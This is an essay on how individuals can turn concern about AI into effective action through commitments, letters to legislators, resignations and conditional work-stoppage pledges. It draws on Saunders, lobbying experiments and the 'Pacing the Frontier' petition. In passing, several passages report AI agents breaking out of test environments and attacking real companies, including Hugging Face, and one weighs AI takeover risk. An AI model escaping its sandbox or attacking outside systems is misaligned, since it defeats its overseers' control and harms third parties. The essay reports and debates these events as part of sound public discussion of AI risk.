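The steps only partly answer the objection. Even after people have asked and signalled, somebody has to sign first, or walk to room C without knowing for certain that the other person is coming. The steps identify that act as something she can do, but to decide whether it is worth the risk, she also needs to estimate how likely the others are to follow and what she would lose if they didn't.

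One commenter on *Ethical Design Patterns* advised people to think carefully about which group they can really say "we" with. This is easier with close friends, who know you well enough to tell you when you are wrong, than with a large public. The commenter also advised people to match their ambition with humility and courage, and to work with larger groups only as fast as they dare. This gives the researcher a reason to start with the five colleagues she eats lunch with rather than with an open letter to the whole industry. However, a demand with a deadline may not leave time to build up slowly.

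### Keeping the act tied to the result

Another reply in the thread defended rules that don't tell anyone what to do. It compared some of them to checksums, numbers that computers use to detect errors in a file. A checksum can reveal an error without showing how to repair it. Similarly, "A country should have a free press" gives an ordinary reader no task, but it helps her notice when her country is in trouble.

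"We should slow AI development" could be useful in the same way. The citizen can take his tasks from the three steps and use the broader norm to judge whether they are achieving anything. If he has written twelve letters in a year and companies are releasing more powerful models faster than before, he has no reason to be satisfied with his letter-writing. The first commenter objected that noticing a problem isn't enough, since companies can keep operating even when people think badly of those who run them. That is true, so the citizen needs a specific task as well as the norm.

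However, the citizen can't tell from the pace of the whole industry whether a particular letter was useful, because that sign is too distant. He needs one closer to the person named in step 2, and he should choose it before he acts. Otherwise he will be tempted to count whatever happens as success.

The sign also has to be one that he would be less likely to see if the act weren't working. Suppose the researcher thinks there is an even chance that the executive is open to outside testing. If he is, there is an 80 per cent chance that he will answer her memo within two weeks, and if he isn't, there is a 30 per cent chance that he will answer out of politeness. If two weeks pass without an answer, the chance that he is open to the idea falls to

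(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 22%.

After a second memo goes unanswered, it falls to about 8 per cent, assuming the two silences are independent. By then she would do better to approach someone else than to write a third memo.

The citizen's letter should ask for the legislator's position, because he will learn nothing from the standard reply thanking him for his interest. If she answers that she opposes mandatory testing, he has not changed her mind so far, but he knows her position and perhaps her reasons. He can respond to those reasons in his next letter, or find out which of her colleagues is undecided and look for somebody who lives in that colleague's district.

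## What can a personal commitment to shape AI policy look like, and does it work?

Doing one useful thing this week is much easier than still doing useful things in two years, when the citizen has less free time and the researcher has a better job to lose. A *personal commitment* is a decision about how to act in the future that a person intends to keep under pressure. Some commitments cover a person's time and attention, such as the proposal to think about AI policy for five minutes a week. Others cover what she says in letters and testimony, how she votes, what she does at work, or when she will leave her job.

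| What it binds | Badly formed | Well formed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time and attention | "I'll keep up with AI policy." | "Every Sunday after dinner I'll spend half an hour on AI policy, and finish by writing down one act and the person it should affect." |
| Speaking | "I'll speak up when it matters." | "If a bill on AI testing gets a committee hearing, I'll write to my legislator within three days and ask how she will vote." |
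| Conduct at work | "I won't do anything unsafe." | "I won't sign a test report that leaves out a failure I know about. If someone asks me to, I'll object in writing the same day." |
| Conditions for leaving | "I'll quit if the company stops caring about safety." | "If the company releases a model that failed its own test for biological weapons, and nobody answers my written objection within 30 days, I'll resign." |

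A well-formed commitment names an event that the person will recognise and an act that she controls. A badly formed one describes an attitude, and it is hard for her to notice when she is breaking it, because a company that stops caring about safety changes gradually and doesn't announce it.

A commitment can be too precise. If the researcher promises to resign when a model fails a particular test, the company can drop the test, and her condition will never be met. She should therefore write down the condition's purpose and set a date to reread the commitment. She also needs enough savings to live on for a while, or she may be unable to resign.

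### Why decide in advance?

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that people need plans because they have little time to deliberate and have to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. On this view, the researcher has a reason to commit now even if she can think clearly when the time comes. Once the aide has decided to draft a clause by Friday, he can move on to working out how. He can turn down a meeting that would take up all of Thursday, and a colleague can promise to check the draft on Monday. None of this works if he reconsiders the decision every morning, so Bratman thought it usually rational to stick to a plan unless something new comes up.

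In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), Richard Holton used the word *resolutions* for plans that people make because they expect to be tempted. A smoker who resolves to quit knows that he will want a cigarette on Friday night. Holton pointed out that temptation often changes what people think as well as what they want, so by Friday night the smoker may sincerely believe that one cigarette would do him no harm. If he reconsiders then, he will rely on the judgement that his resolution was meant to guard against. On Holton's account, weakness of will is revising a resolution too readily, and it can be rational to refuse to reconsider one.

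This fits the researcher's condition for leaving better than it fits the citizen's Sunday half-hour. Suppose the company releases the model that failed its test. She may own shares that she will lose if she leaves, and her friends on the team will tell her that the next model will be safer and that her replacement would be worse. Some of this may be true, but she could have predicted all of it when she wrote the condition, so hearing it on the day isn't a good reason to change her mind. She would have a good reason if the company showed her that the test was faulty. It would help to write down in advance which discoveries would count.

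### William Saunders's eight principles

William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, has publicly described how he tried to do something like this. He spent three years on teams preparing for AI systems smarter than the people who supervise them, then resigned. In 2024 he explained his reasoning in an essay, *Principles for the AGI Race*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly most of what a human can.

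While at OpenAI, Saunders sometimes imagined that he had been a physicist in the 1940s. He thought he might have joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler from getting the atomic bomb first, and then watched in horror as the United States used it on Japan. Both decisions had plausible arguments from consequences behind them. He concluded that picking whichever act seems best is unreliable when your picture of the world may be wrong and the people around you may be biasing or even deceiving you. He wanted rules that would still work in worlds where he was mistaken:

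1. Seek authority for your decisions that is as broad and legitimate as circumstances allow.
2. Don't impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit.
3. When racing, have an exit strategy, with written conditions for stopping.
4. Keep accurate information about how close the race is.
5. Weigh how bad it would be for your opponent to win against the risks of racing.
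6. Seriously attempt alternatives to racing, such as negotiation.
7. Don't give power to people or structures that nobody can hold to account.
8. Notice when you can't uphold your own principles.

Saunders uses "racing" to mean doing something that would otherwise be bad for other people, on the grounds that the world will be better off if you win. The warning signs for the last principle include having information withheld from you, losing access to people with power, and seeing bad decisions go uncorrected. Saunders thinks the safest default in that position is to leave.

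Saunders began working out these ideas when OpenAI was discussing its preparedness framework, a set of categories for measuring how dangerous its models were. The first draft didn't say whether the company would release a model it had rated "Critical", the most dangerous level. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several others argued for a commitment not to release such models until the company had reduced the risk, and he credits OpenAI with making it. But the chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers, which troubled Saunders under the first principle. He saw almost no serious attempt to follow the four principles on racing. After the board crisis of November 2023, he no longer trusted the company's leadership to act in good faith.

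Saunders had meant to leave OpenAI quietly. He decided to speak out after learning that departing employees could lose vested shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company, under agreements that OpenAI had kept secret from current staff. OpenAI has since taken steps to undo these arrangements, though Saunders says it did so only under pressure.

By the standard of the table above, these principles are only partly well formed. They gave Saunders things to look out for, but he doesn't describe deciding beforehand what event would make him resign. He says his discomfort grew until he felt he needed to resign. He published the principles after resigning, so we can't tell from the essay whether they caused his decision or only helped him explain it.

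Saunders does report one cleaner use of his principles. He wrote them down before reading Anthropic's letter on SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to disclose their safety measures. Anthropic had successfully argued against creating a new state body to oversee such models, and Saunders thought this went against his first principle. Because he had already written the principle down, he couldn't have shaped it to suit his reaction to the letter. A researcher can do the same by writing down what she would expect from a responsible company before hers announces its next policy.

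### What his critics said, and what he gave up

One commenter doubted that seeking *broad* authority was wise, and quoted an essay on how an organisation that tries to answer to "the public" ends up answering to the lowest common denominator. When someone misunderstands a statement, the organisation says less, which leads to more misunderstanding, until a public relations department does all the talking. The essay's alternative was a small group, such as auditors, who watch the organisation closely and whom outsiders can watch in turn. Saunders replied that he had left this principle too vague and had perhaps been too idealistic. He still wanted to know whether a company was trying to answer to a wider group of people at all.

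For an individual, committing to a small group seems plainly better than committing to the public, because the public won't check in regularly. The researcher could tell two friends who no longer work in the industry what would make her leave, and ask them to call her every three months.

Another dispute was over how large a benefit must be to justify a risk to others. Saunders had suggested that benefits slightly greater than the harms would not be enough, but that benefits ten times as large might be. A commenter replied with a hypothetical case in which an American AI project carries an 8 per cent risk of AI taking over, a reckless Chinese project carries a 50 per cent risk, and independent reviewers find both estimates reasonable. The danger the American project might avert is only about six times the danger it creates, so a rule requiring a tenfold benefit would forbid it. The commenter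 thought most honest and responsible developers would have to stop under such a rule, though he conceded that it might still be a good one.

Saunders withdrew the tenfold margin for comparisons of this kind and suggested instead requiring about 95 per cent confidence that an act does more good than harm, after allowing for your own bias. This standard may be almost as strict in practice, since few people who know how uncertain AI forecasts are could honestly claim such confidence. He remained suspicious of anyone who finds that the benefits exactly offset the harms and decides to release.

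He also conceded that principles can't replace judgement about one's options. He doesn't blame somebody who thinks the matter through, decides that her company is in the wrong, and stays because she sees no better way to help. But he thinks she should keep in mind what she believes is wrong. She might, for example, note what chance of success a campaign for a pause would need before she would quit and support it. He finds it somewhat blameworthy not to ask the question at all.

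### Should you promise what you probably won't do?

Saunders's concession raises a problem about commitments in general, because people often know they may not keep them. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave the standard example in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has time, so it would be best for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it. If he declines, somebody else will write a slightly worse review.

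Jackson and Pargetter concluded that he ought to decline, because he would not actually write the review if he accepted. Philosophers call this view *actualism*. *Possibilists* say that he ought to accept, because the best thing he can do is accept and then write the review. Actualism appears to excuse him from a duty because he is lazy, while possibilism implies that he should accept even though the editor will end up with no review.

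The researcher could easily be in his position. Suppose a legislative committee invites her to give evidence on how AI companies test their models, and an academic will take her place if she declines. Say that good evidence from her is worth 10, the academic's evidence is worth 6, and an empty chair is worth nothing. If *p* is the chance that she will prepare properly and turn up, accepting is worth 10*p*, so she should accept if *p* is more than 60 per cent.

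That calculation treats her future conduct as something that can only be predicted. The aide choosing witnesses for the hearing might reasonably treat it that way, but the researcher can influence *p*. Douglas Portmore has defended a view between the other two, on which people should choose the best course that they would carry out if they formed the right intentions now. If a plan she could make today would get her to the hearing, she can't decline on the grounds that she is unreliable. If no such plan would work, saying that she could have gone doesn't help anyone.

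A smaller promise is often better. If she has only an even chance of preparing full testimony, accepting is worth 5, which is less than declining. A two-page written statement due on Friday might be worth 7 and have a 95 per cent chance of arriving, so its expected value would be 6.65. That beats declining if the committee would otherwise get nothing better than the academic's 6. The aide would probably prefer the statement too, since he could plan around it.

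### How much do if-then plans help?

Psychologists have tested a simple way to help people do what they intend, called an *if-then plan*. It ties an act to a cue, as in "If I have finished dinner on Sunday, then I'll open the folder on AI policy." In 2006, Peter Gollwitzer, who introduced the idea, and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of such plans. On average, people who made them did better at reaching their goals than people who didn't, by 0.65 standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, the average planner did better than about 74 per cent of people without a plan.

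Sheeran and colleagues returned to the question in 2024 with 642 tests and found average effects of 0.27 to 0.66 of a standard deviation, depending on the kind of outcome. Plans worked better when people strongly wanted to reach the goal, when the plan had an if-then form, and when they rehearsed it.

As a rough illustration, suppose the researcher has a 50 per cent chance of preparing her testimony and a plan moves her along the bell curve by these amounts. An effect of 0.27 would raise her chance to 61 per cent, barely enough to justify accepting, and an effect of 0.65 would raise it to 74 per cent. If she started at 40 per cent, the smaller effect would raise her chance only to 51 per cent, so she should still decline, while the larger would raise it to 65 per cent.

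Many of these tests concerned ordinary goals, such as exercising more or finishing a piece of work, so they are good evidence about the citizen's half-hour on Sundays. They are weaker evidence about resigning, because forgetting is seldom the only reason people fail to resign. The researcher can still use if-then plans for the small steps that resigning involves, such as "If nobody has answered my objection by the 30th, I'll ring Anna that evening and read her what I wrote."

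### Do legislators respond?

A person can keep a commitment to shape AI policy without changing any policy. The best evidence on whether speaking to legislators works comes from field experiments, in which researchers randomly choose which legislators hear from people and then compare how the two groups of legislators act.

Daniel Bergan ran an experiment in New Hampshire, published in 2009, in which legislators were sent e-mails supporting a bill. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, a post that reviews the evidence for people who want to campaign on subjects including AI, an average of about three e-mails per legislator raised support for the bill by 20 percentage points. Each legislator represented only about 3,000 people, which may help explain why so few e-mails had this effect.

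For *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Bergan and Cole worked with a coalition that wanted Michigan to require schools to have anti-bullying policies. A consulting firm telephoned voters, read them a short description of the bill, and offered to connect them to their legislator immediately. Bergan and Cole randomly assigned legislators to get about 22, 33 or 65 calls from constituents, or none. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

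If the 22 calls shared that effect equally, each would have accounted for about half a point, or one changed vote for every 180 calls. But the effect probably wasn't shared equally. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) reports that more calls had no more effect than fewer, perhaps because state legislators rarely hear from anyone. The first few callers may therefore matter a good deal and the sixtieth hardly at all. Bergan also warns that the effect would presumably be smaller on a well-publicized issue that divides the parties. The bullying bill didn't get much publicity or divide the parties much, but AI now gets plenty of publicity.

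People who are not constituents seem to have less success influencing legislators. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) describes four experiments in two state legislatures, in which lobbyists gave legislators factual briefings on bills. In one, a disabled veteran who knew the legislature well visited legislators to discuss bills on veterans' affairs, while a legislative staffer gave other legislators the same information. In the other three, lobbyists for colleges e-mailed legislators about education funding, and the researchers counted how many tweeted in support.

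| Who provided the information | Legislators who backed the bill in public | Those not given it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Veteran, in person | 13.5% | 16.3% |
| Legislative staffer, in person | 26.7% | 16.3% |
| College lobbyist, 2016 | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| The same lobbyist, 2017 | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Head of a college association | 0% | 0% |

Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust a nonpartisan staffer more than an advocate, which would be encouraging for the aide, but their figures support this only weakly. By chance, the staffer got more of the bills that were already popular. When the researchers adjusted for this, the estimated effect of his briefings fell from over 10 points to 4, with a standard error of 3.1, so the true effect could easily be zero. An earlier study with the same staffer found an effect of about 5 points, which makes the conclusion more believable.

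The null results have limits too. In the 2016 and 2017 experiments, every legislator got an e-mail asking for a tweet, and only some also got a page of research, so these experiments test whether facts add anything to a request and can't show whether the request itself worked. All four experiments also took place after other people had largely settled the content of the bills. Camp and colleagues acknowledge that lobbying may matter more earlier, when somebody is deciding what a bill should contain, which is the stage where the aide does most of his work.

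In a 2020 experiment by Alan Yan, calls from an interest group's staff made no difference to state legislators, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. So a citizen may be better able than a professional lobbyist to influence his own legislator, at least on a bill that few other people have called about. His advantage is greater in a state legislature than in Congress, where an office typically received 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013.

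*Writing Your Representatives* uses these results to estimate that it takes about 17,000 messages to change the outcome of one vote in Michigan's legislature, and about 2.2 million in Congress. The figure for Congress is little more than a guess, because the model scales it up from two experiments on one bill each. If it is right and a letter takes half an hour, writing to Congress is worthwhile when a good law on AI would be worth more than 1.1 million hours in total to the people it affects, or about twelve seconds for each American.

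### How many lawmakers have noticed AI, and how many have acted?

No such experiment has tested letters or briefings on the risks of advanced AI. The available evidence is mostly counts, many of them made by the people whose work they measure.

In mid-2026, a campaigner who runs an AI policy think tank counted about 40 members of Congress (about 7 per cent) who had publicly discussed AGI or the loss of human control over AI, up from a handful in early 2023. The count came with an estimate that the number doubles roughly every five and a half months. That rate can't hold for the whole period, because five members at the start of 2023 would have grown to more members than Congress has.

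*What Washington Says About AGI* uses a different method and reaches a lower figure, roughly 20 members who take AGI seriously. One language model searched for every member's public statements and another scored them, though the author calls such scoring subjective and noisy. The names are more informative than the total, because at least two of the 20, the Republican representatives Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie, worry about losing a race to China and don't discuss the risk of extinction. A campaigner who persuades a legislator that AGI is coming may therefore win a vote for faster AI development.

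In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI has concentrated on briefing lawmakers one at a time about the risk of human extinction and asking each to publicly support binding rules. Andrea Miotti (2026) reports in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that its staff had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 congressional offices by March 2026. By May, 125 members of Britain's national and devolved legislatures had signed the group's statement, as lgonza (2026) reports in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* About three staff did this work over sixteen months.

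All of these numbers come from ControlAI or its allies. lgonza and a co-author disclose that they belong to a community that some ControlAI staff founded, and they let ControlAI comment on their draft. There is no reason to doubt that 125 politicians signed, since anyone can check the public list. It is harder to tell whether the briefings caused them to sign. About half of the politicians who met ControlAI and had not already backed it later signed, but a politician who agrees to a meeting about extinction is probably more open to the idea than one who doesn't reply.

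lgonza also gives a figure that matters to the citizen. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 e-mails to politicians, and the group credits these with about five to ten signatures. That is one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 e-mails. The citizen's guess that his letter had a 1 in 400 chance of working now looks optimistic, unless his letter is much better than the usual e-mail or his legislator gets very few. On the other hand, ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* says that recruiting became easier after the first 40 or 50 supporters, partly because more constituents were writing in. If so, some e-mails helped win signatures that the group counts under meetings.

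A politician can sign the statement, which calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, without committing to vote for any particular law. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prohibit superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The following month, The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had urged the prime minister to back a ban. But bills of this kind rarely become law without the government's support, and according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, Sobel's was unlikely to get much further than its second reading, scheduled for 13 November.

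The United States has a similar gap. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills in September 2026 that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. Both bills were in committee when The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) described them. Since the Trump administration opposes strict regulation, supporters might have to override a veto. That takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, as Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Even if all 40 members who had discussed AGI or loss of control were in favour, they would fall far short.

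### What one resignation did

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the race to build self-improving AI might end in human extinction. Within days, three senators, two of them Republicans, were negotiating an AI safety bill. People with knowledge of the talks told the news site Semafor that his resignation was a large part of the motive, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026).

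Coxon's influence is easy to overstate. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) shows that Sanders had already announced his bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September, although Common Dreams described him seizing on Coxon's statement and promising such a bill. Legislators were also already paying attention when Coxon spoke, because AI agents had broken out of their test environments and attacked real companies that summer. When Saunders resigned two years earlier, there had been no such events. California's legislature did pass SB 1047, the bill he defended, but the governor vetoed it.

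The researcher therefore can't count on a resignation having this effect, even if the company would struggle to replace her. But she can decide beforehand what she would say if she left, and find out whether she would be free to say it. Saunders learned about the agreement that threatened his shares only when he was leaving. She could ask a lawyer to read her contract this month, while she has no plans to leave.

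## Can letters and pledges turn scattered people into a group that can act?

A company that can replace one researcher who resigns would struggle if several hundred stopped work on the same day, but the researchers have no way to decide together to do that. Lawford-Smith, who denies that an unorganised group can have an obligation, offers two remedies. People can become more responsive to one another, so that they act together when needed without anyone directing them. Or they can form groups in advance that can make decisions and assign tasks.

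Her example of responsiveness is a student who sees others painting signs for a protest and starts attaching the finished ones to pieces of wood. In a more extreme example, every prisoner in a labour camp is prepared to die for freedom. They can't talk to one another, but as soon as one disobeys an order, the others join the revolt.

Few workplaces resemble that camp, but Lawford-Smith thinks people can prepare by publicising what counts as a violation of their values and what each person should do about it. Staff at an AI company might all know that anyone who hears of a missing test result should ask for it in writing. As in the subway car, this works only if people agree on the goal and know their parts. Those conditions don't hold for slowing AI development, so the second remedy looks more promising, and Lawford-Smith already thinks it slightly more reliable.

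Nobody can form a group alone, so Lawford-Smith, following Collins's 2013 proposal, gives individuals duties only to take steps towards forming one. A person can signal that she is willing, go first once enough others have signalled, follow somebody else who goes first, or persuade people who are holding back. She may also have a duty to join an existing group and improve it, which would fit the citizen's case if he has a union.

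Even willing people may disagree about the aim or who should lead. Lawford-Smith thinks they are more likely to succeed if they start with a clear aim, known roles and a way of choosing leaders. A letter can supply the aim, and a pledge can also tell people what to do and when.

### Why a willing crowd may stand still

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might break out. Each has a *threshold*, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which leads the person with a threshold of 1 to join. Those two lead the person with a threshold of 2 to join, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

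If the second person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter pointed out that a newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as respectable citizens watching a lone troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical.

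He also considered thresholds that follow a bell curve around an average of 25. With a standard deviation of 12, about four people out of 100 end up joining, but with 13, nearly everyone does, because the wider spread includes a few more people willing to start.

If the 100 people are researchers who might refuse to work on a project, one refusal doesn't mean the other 99 are content. Managers might well think it does, and so might the 99.

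A *conditional pledge*, which takes effect only when a stated number of people have made it, can close the gap in the second crowd. Suppose an organiser asks people to promise to act once three have promised. The person with a threshold of 0 and the two people who now have a threshold of 2 can all accept, since each of those two will have two companions. When these three act, the person with a threshold of 3 joins them, then the person with a threshold of 4, and so on until all 100 are taking part. A trigger of two would have failed, because only the person with a threshold of 0 would have accepted it.

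The pledge also removes much of the risk of a stag hunt, because nobody has to give up the hare until enough others have promised to hunt the stag. But an organiser can't see people's thresholds, so they have to ask people or guess where the gap in them is.

### A pledge for AI researchers

In May 2026 a member of LessWrong proposed such a pledge in *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* The author took the idea partly from synthetic biologists who couldn't rule out a catastrophe and so had agreed to stop work on "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules.

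Each researcher would promise to stop advancing AI capabilities for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of every leading AI company made the same promise. The author left both numbers open and suggested the following procedure:

1. Survey the companies' employees to find out what version of the pledge they would sign, and what stops them.
2. If there is enough support, open a secure website where employees pledge under their real names and prove where they work.
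3. Publish a running count for each company, without naming the company or the people.
4. If every company reaches *N*, publish the names. The stoppage then begins.

The author listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Requiring signers at all seven means that none of them hands the lead to a rival by stopping, but it also lets the least willing workforce block the pledge. If each company independently has a 90 per cent chance of reaching *N*, the chance that all seven do is 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent. Leaving out the two Chinese companies raises it to 59 per cent, though the author wasn't sure that Western researchers would still take part. A commenter estimated that the companies he trusted least were only two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long pause would need people from xAI.

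Signers could spend the stoppage on holiday or unpaid leave, or walk out against their managers' wishes. They could also come in and work only on safety, which would let some of them keep monitoring the models.

With a fixed number of months, the signers don't have to agree on when to go back. But if the managers offered outside audits after two weeks, nobody could accept the offer on the signers' behalf, whereas a union could bargain for its members. By Lawford-Smith's conditions, the signers would only just count as a group agent. Someone has set a goal and a rule, and the signers follow the rule, but it covers only one decision.

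It is also uncertain how much a stoppage would slow progress. The same commenter suggested that progress might depend more on the amount of resources, such as data, than on researchers. The author replied that the companies still needed their researchers, but agreed that the period when a walkout could have a major effect might be ending.

Verifying signers is harder than writing the pledge. The website has to confirm where a signer works without alerting the employer, and the author doubted that anyone could check a work e-mail address without any risk. Signers also need a way to withdraw, especially if they change jobs. Even perfectly verifying employment wouldn't show that a signer was sincere. A manager who wanted to sabotage the plan could recruit colleagues to pledge falsely, so that the names became public and the stoppage began with too few real participants.

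Confidentiality protects signers only until the trigger, after which their employers can see who they are and may dismiss them. About two thirds of the leading AI researchers in the United States studied elsewhere, and those on a visa tied to their job, such as the H-1B, would have 60 days to find another sponsor if dismissed. Researchers in China might face more than dismissal. American labour law protects many employees who act together over pay and conditions, but whether it would protect a work stoppage over how fast a company develops its products is less clear.

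The author thought the pledge could be useful even if it never took effect. A public count would show how many researchers were willing to make a sacrifice, which is stronger evidence of concern than a signature on a statement. The author added that a low count would also strengthen the case for regulation, by showing that the industry won't restrain itself. This second argument seems too convenient, because a low count might only show that researchers didn't trust the website or thought their own work was safe.

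The author could not lead the project and offered it to anyone who wanted to take it up.

### What earlier signers did next

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage under a programme called Project Maven. About 4,000 of the company's roughly 85,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

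The signers got most of what they asked for, though fewer than one in twenty employees had signed. But other contractors took over the work, and in February 2025 Google dropped its promise about weapons. The letter had not created a body that could hold the company to it. Some employees did form a union in 2021, but it started with a few hundred members and no right to bargain for other employees. When Google employees held sit-ins against a contract with the Israeli government in April 2024, the company dismissed about 50 people, according to the protesters.

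On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Altman was back in less than a week, so the signers never had to carry out the threat. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. They included the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had signed the letter himself and who left the company six months later.

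This resembles a conditional pledge, except that the condition was the board's behaviour, not the number of signers. Several things made it easy to join. Four identifiable people could grant the demand, Microsoft had offered everybody a job, and a mass departure would have endangered a planned sale of employees' shares. Researchers who stopped work to slow AI down would have none of these advantages. The signers also overruled a board whose job was to hold the company to its mission, so organising the staff of an AI company won't necessarily make it more careful.

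A letter can also work, at least as a warning, with very few names. In 2024, according to The Hill, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, asked AI companies not to forbid criticism over safety. The signers knew things about confidentiality agreements that outsiders didn't, so their letter was useful without hundreds of signatures, although a work stoppage by 13 people would have achieved very little.

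The Free State Project shows that many people may not keep a conditional pledge after its condition is met. Its founder, Jason Sorens, proposed in 2001 that libertarians move to one small American state and influence its politics together. Those who signed the pledge promised to move within five years of the project reaching 20,000 signatures, and they later chose New Hampshire. The project reached 20,000 in February 2016. In 2022, after the five years had passed, it counted a little more than 6,000 people who had moved, about 31 per cent of the number who had pledged.

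Researchers might keep their pledges more often than the Free State Project's signers did, because leaving a project for a few months is easier than moving house, and fifteen years is a long time to wait for a trigger. But anyone who sets *N* should still expect some signers to break their pledges. In the company with 1,000 employees, 600 have to stop work to win outside audits. If 90 per cent of signers keep the pledge, the organisers need about 670 pledges to get 600 people on average. At the Free State Project's rate, they would need more than 1,900, nearly twice as many people as the company employs.

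### "Pacing the Frontier"

Two months after the LessWrong proposal, employees of the AI companies signed a petition that committed them to much less. This was *Pacing the Frontier*, the petition Betker was sorry to have missed. It appeared on 28 July 2026, soon after the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, recorded 1,134 signatures that day, 267 of them anonymous. Willison put the total at 1,324 by early August.

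The signers wrote that companies might soon automate AI research and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They said society might need "the option to buy time" but that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing frontier AI development, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Fortune (2026) described the tools as a way to slow AI down if that ever became necessary.

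This "we" is much clearer than most. It refers to a list of people, and the letter addresses only the United States government, which can make decisions and would bear the obligation. The aide could act on the letter, because a legislature can pay for research into how to verify an agreement on AI training. However, the signers didn't promise to do anything themselves.

Among them were Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives a count by company from the first evening, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn:

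| Company | Signers | Share of staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Many Meta employees also signed, but xAI's did not. If the letter had been a conditional pledge with *N* set at 200, Anthropic and OpenAI would have reached the trigger and Google would have missed it by one signature. Even with that signature, the lack of signatures from xAI would have prevented the stoppage. Presumably, far fewer people would have signed a promise to stop work.

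Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, criticised the wording as too soft. He wrote that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and its engineers wouldn't begin a statement by praising how it might improve commutes. He also complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's misbehaving models or the end of humanity.

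thezvi thought this vagueness was deliberate and correct, because it let people sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or whether it was time to slow down. Both have a point. A vague letter attracts more names but tells each reader less about what the others would do. From this one, the researcher learned that hundreds of her colleagues wanted the option of a slower pace. She still didn't know whether even one of them would refuse an assignment.

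A letter that asks for so little can still change what people are willing to say. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", but he attributed his alarm to the Hugging Face attack, which preceded the letter, so it is hard to tell how much the letter influenced him.

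### Three steps, one of them taken alone

On 12 September the chief executive of Anthropic wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). He was asking for enough time to make models safe and let outsiders check the work. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* makes clear that he wasn't calling for a halt to training.

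Amodei's "we" has the same problem as Betker's, but he divided the task into three steps. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), describes most of their results up to the start of December.

| Step | Who has to agree | Result by the start of December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside evaluators work inside AI companies | Each company, for itself | Evaluators had begun work at Anthropic |
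| Companies and democratic governments govern the pace of AI together | Rival companies and legislators | Amodei was proposing principles for a law |
| The United States coordinates with China on safety | Both governments | The White House had taken steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents |

Anthropic controlled the first step and sought to influence the other two. It committed to the first without waiting for anyone, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the access was to be permanent. Altman soon promised that OpenAI would "do the same". In Lawford-Smith's terms, Anthropic acted as the trigger and OpenAI responded.

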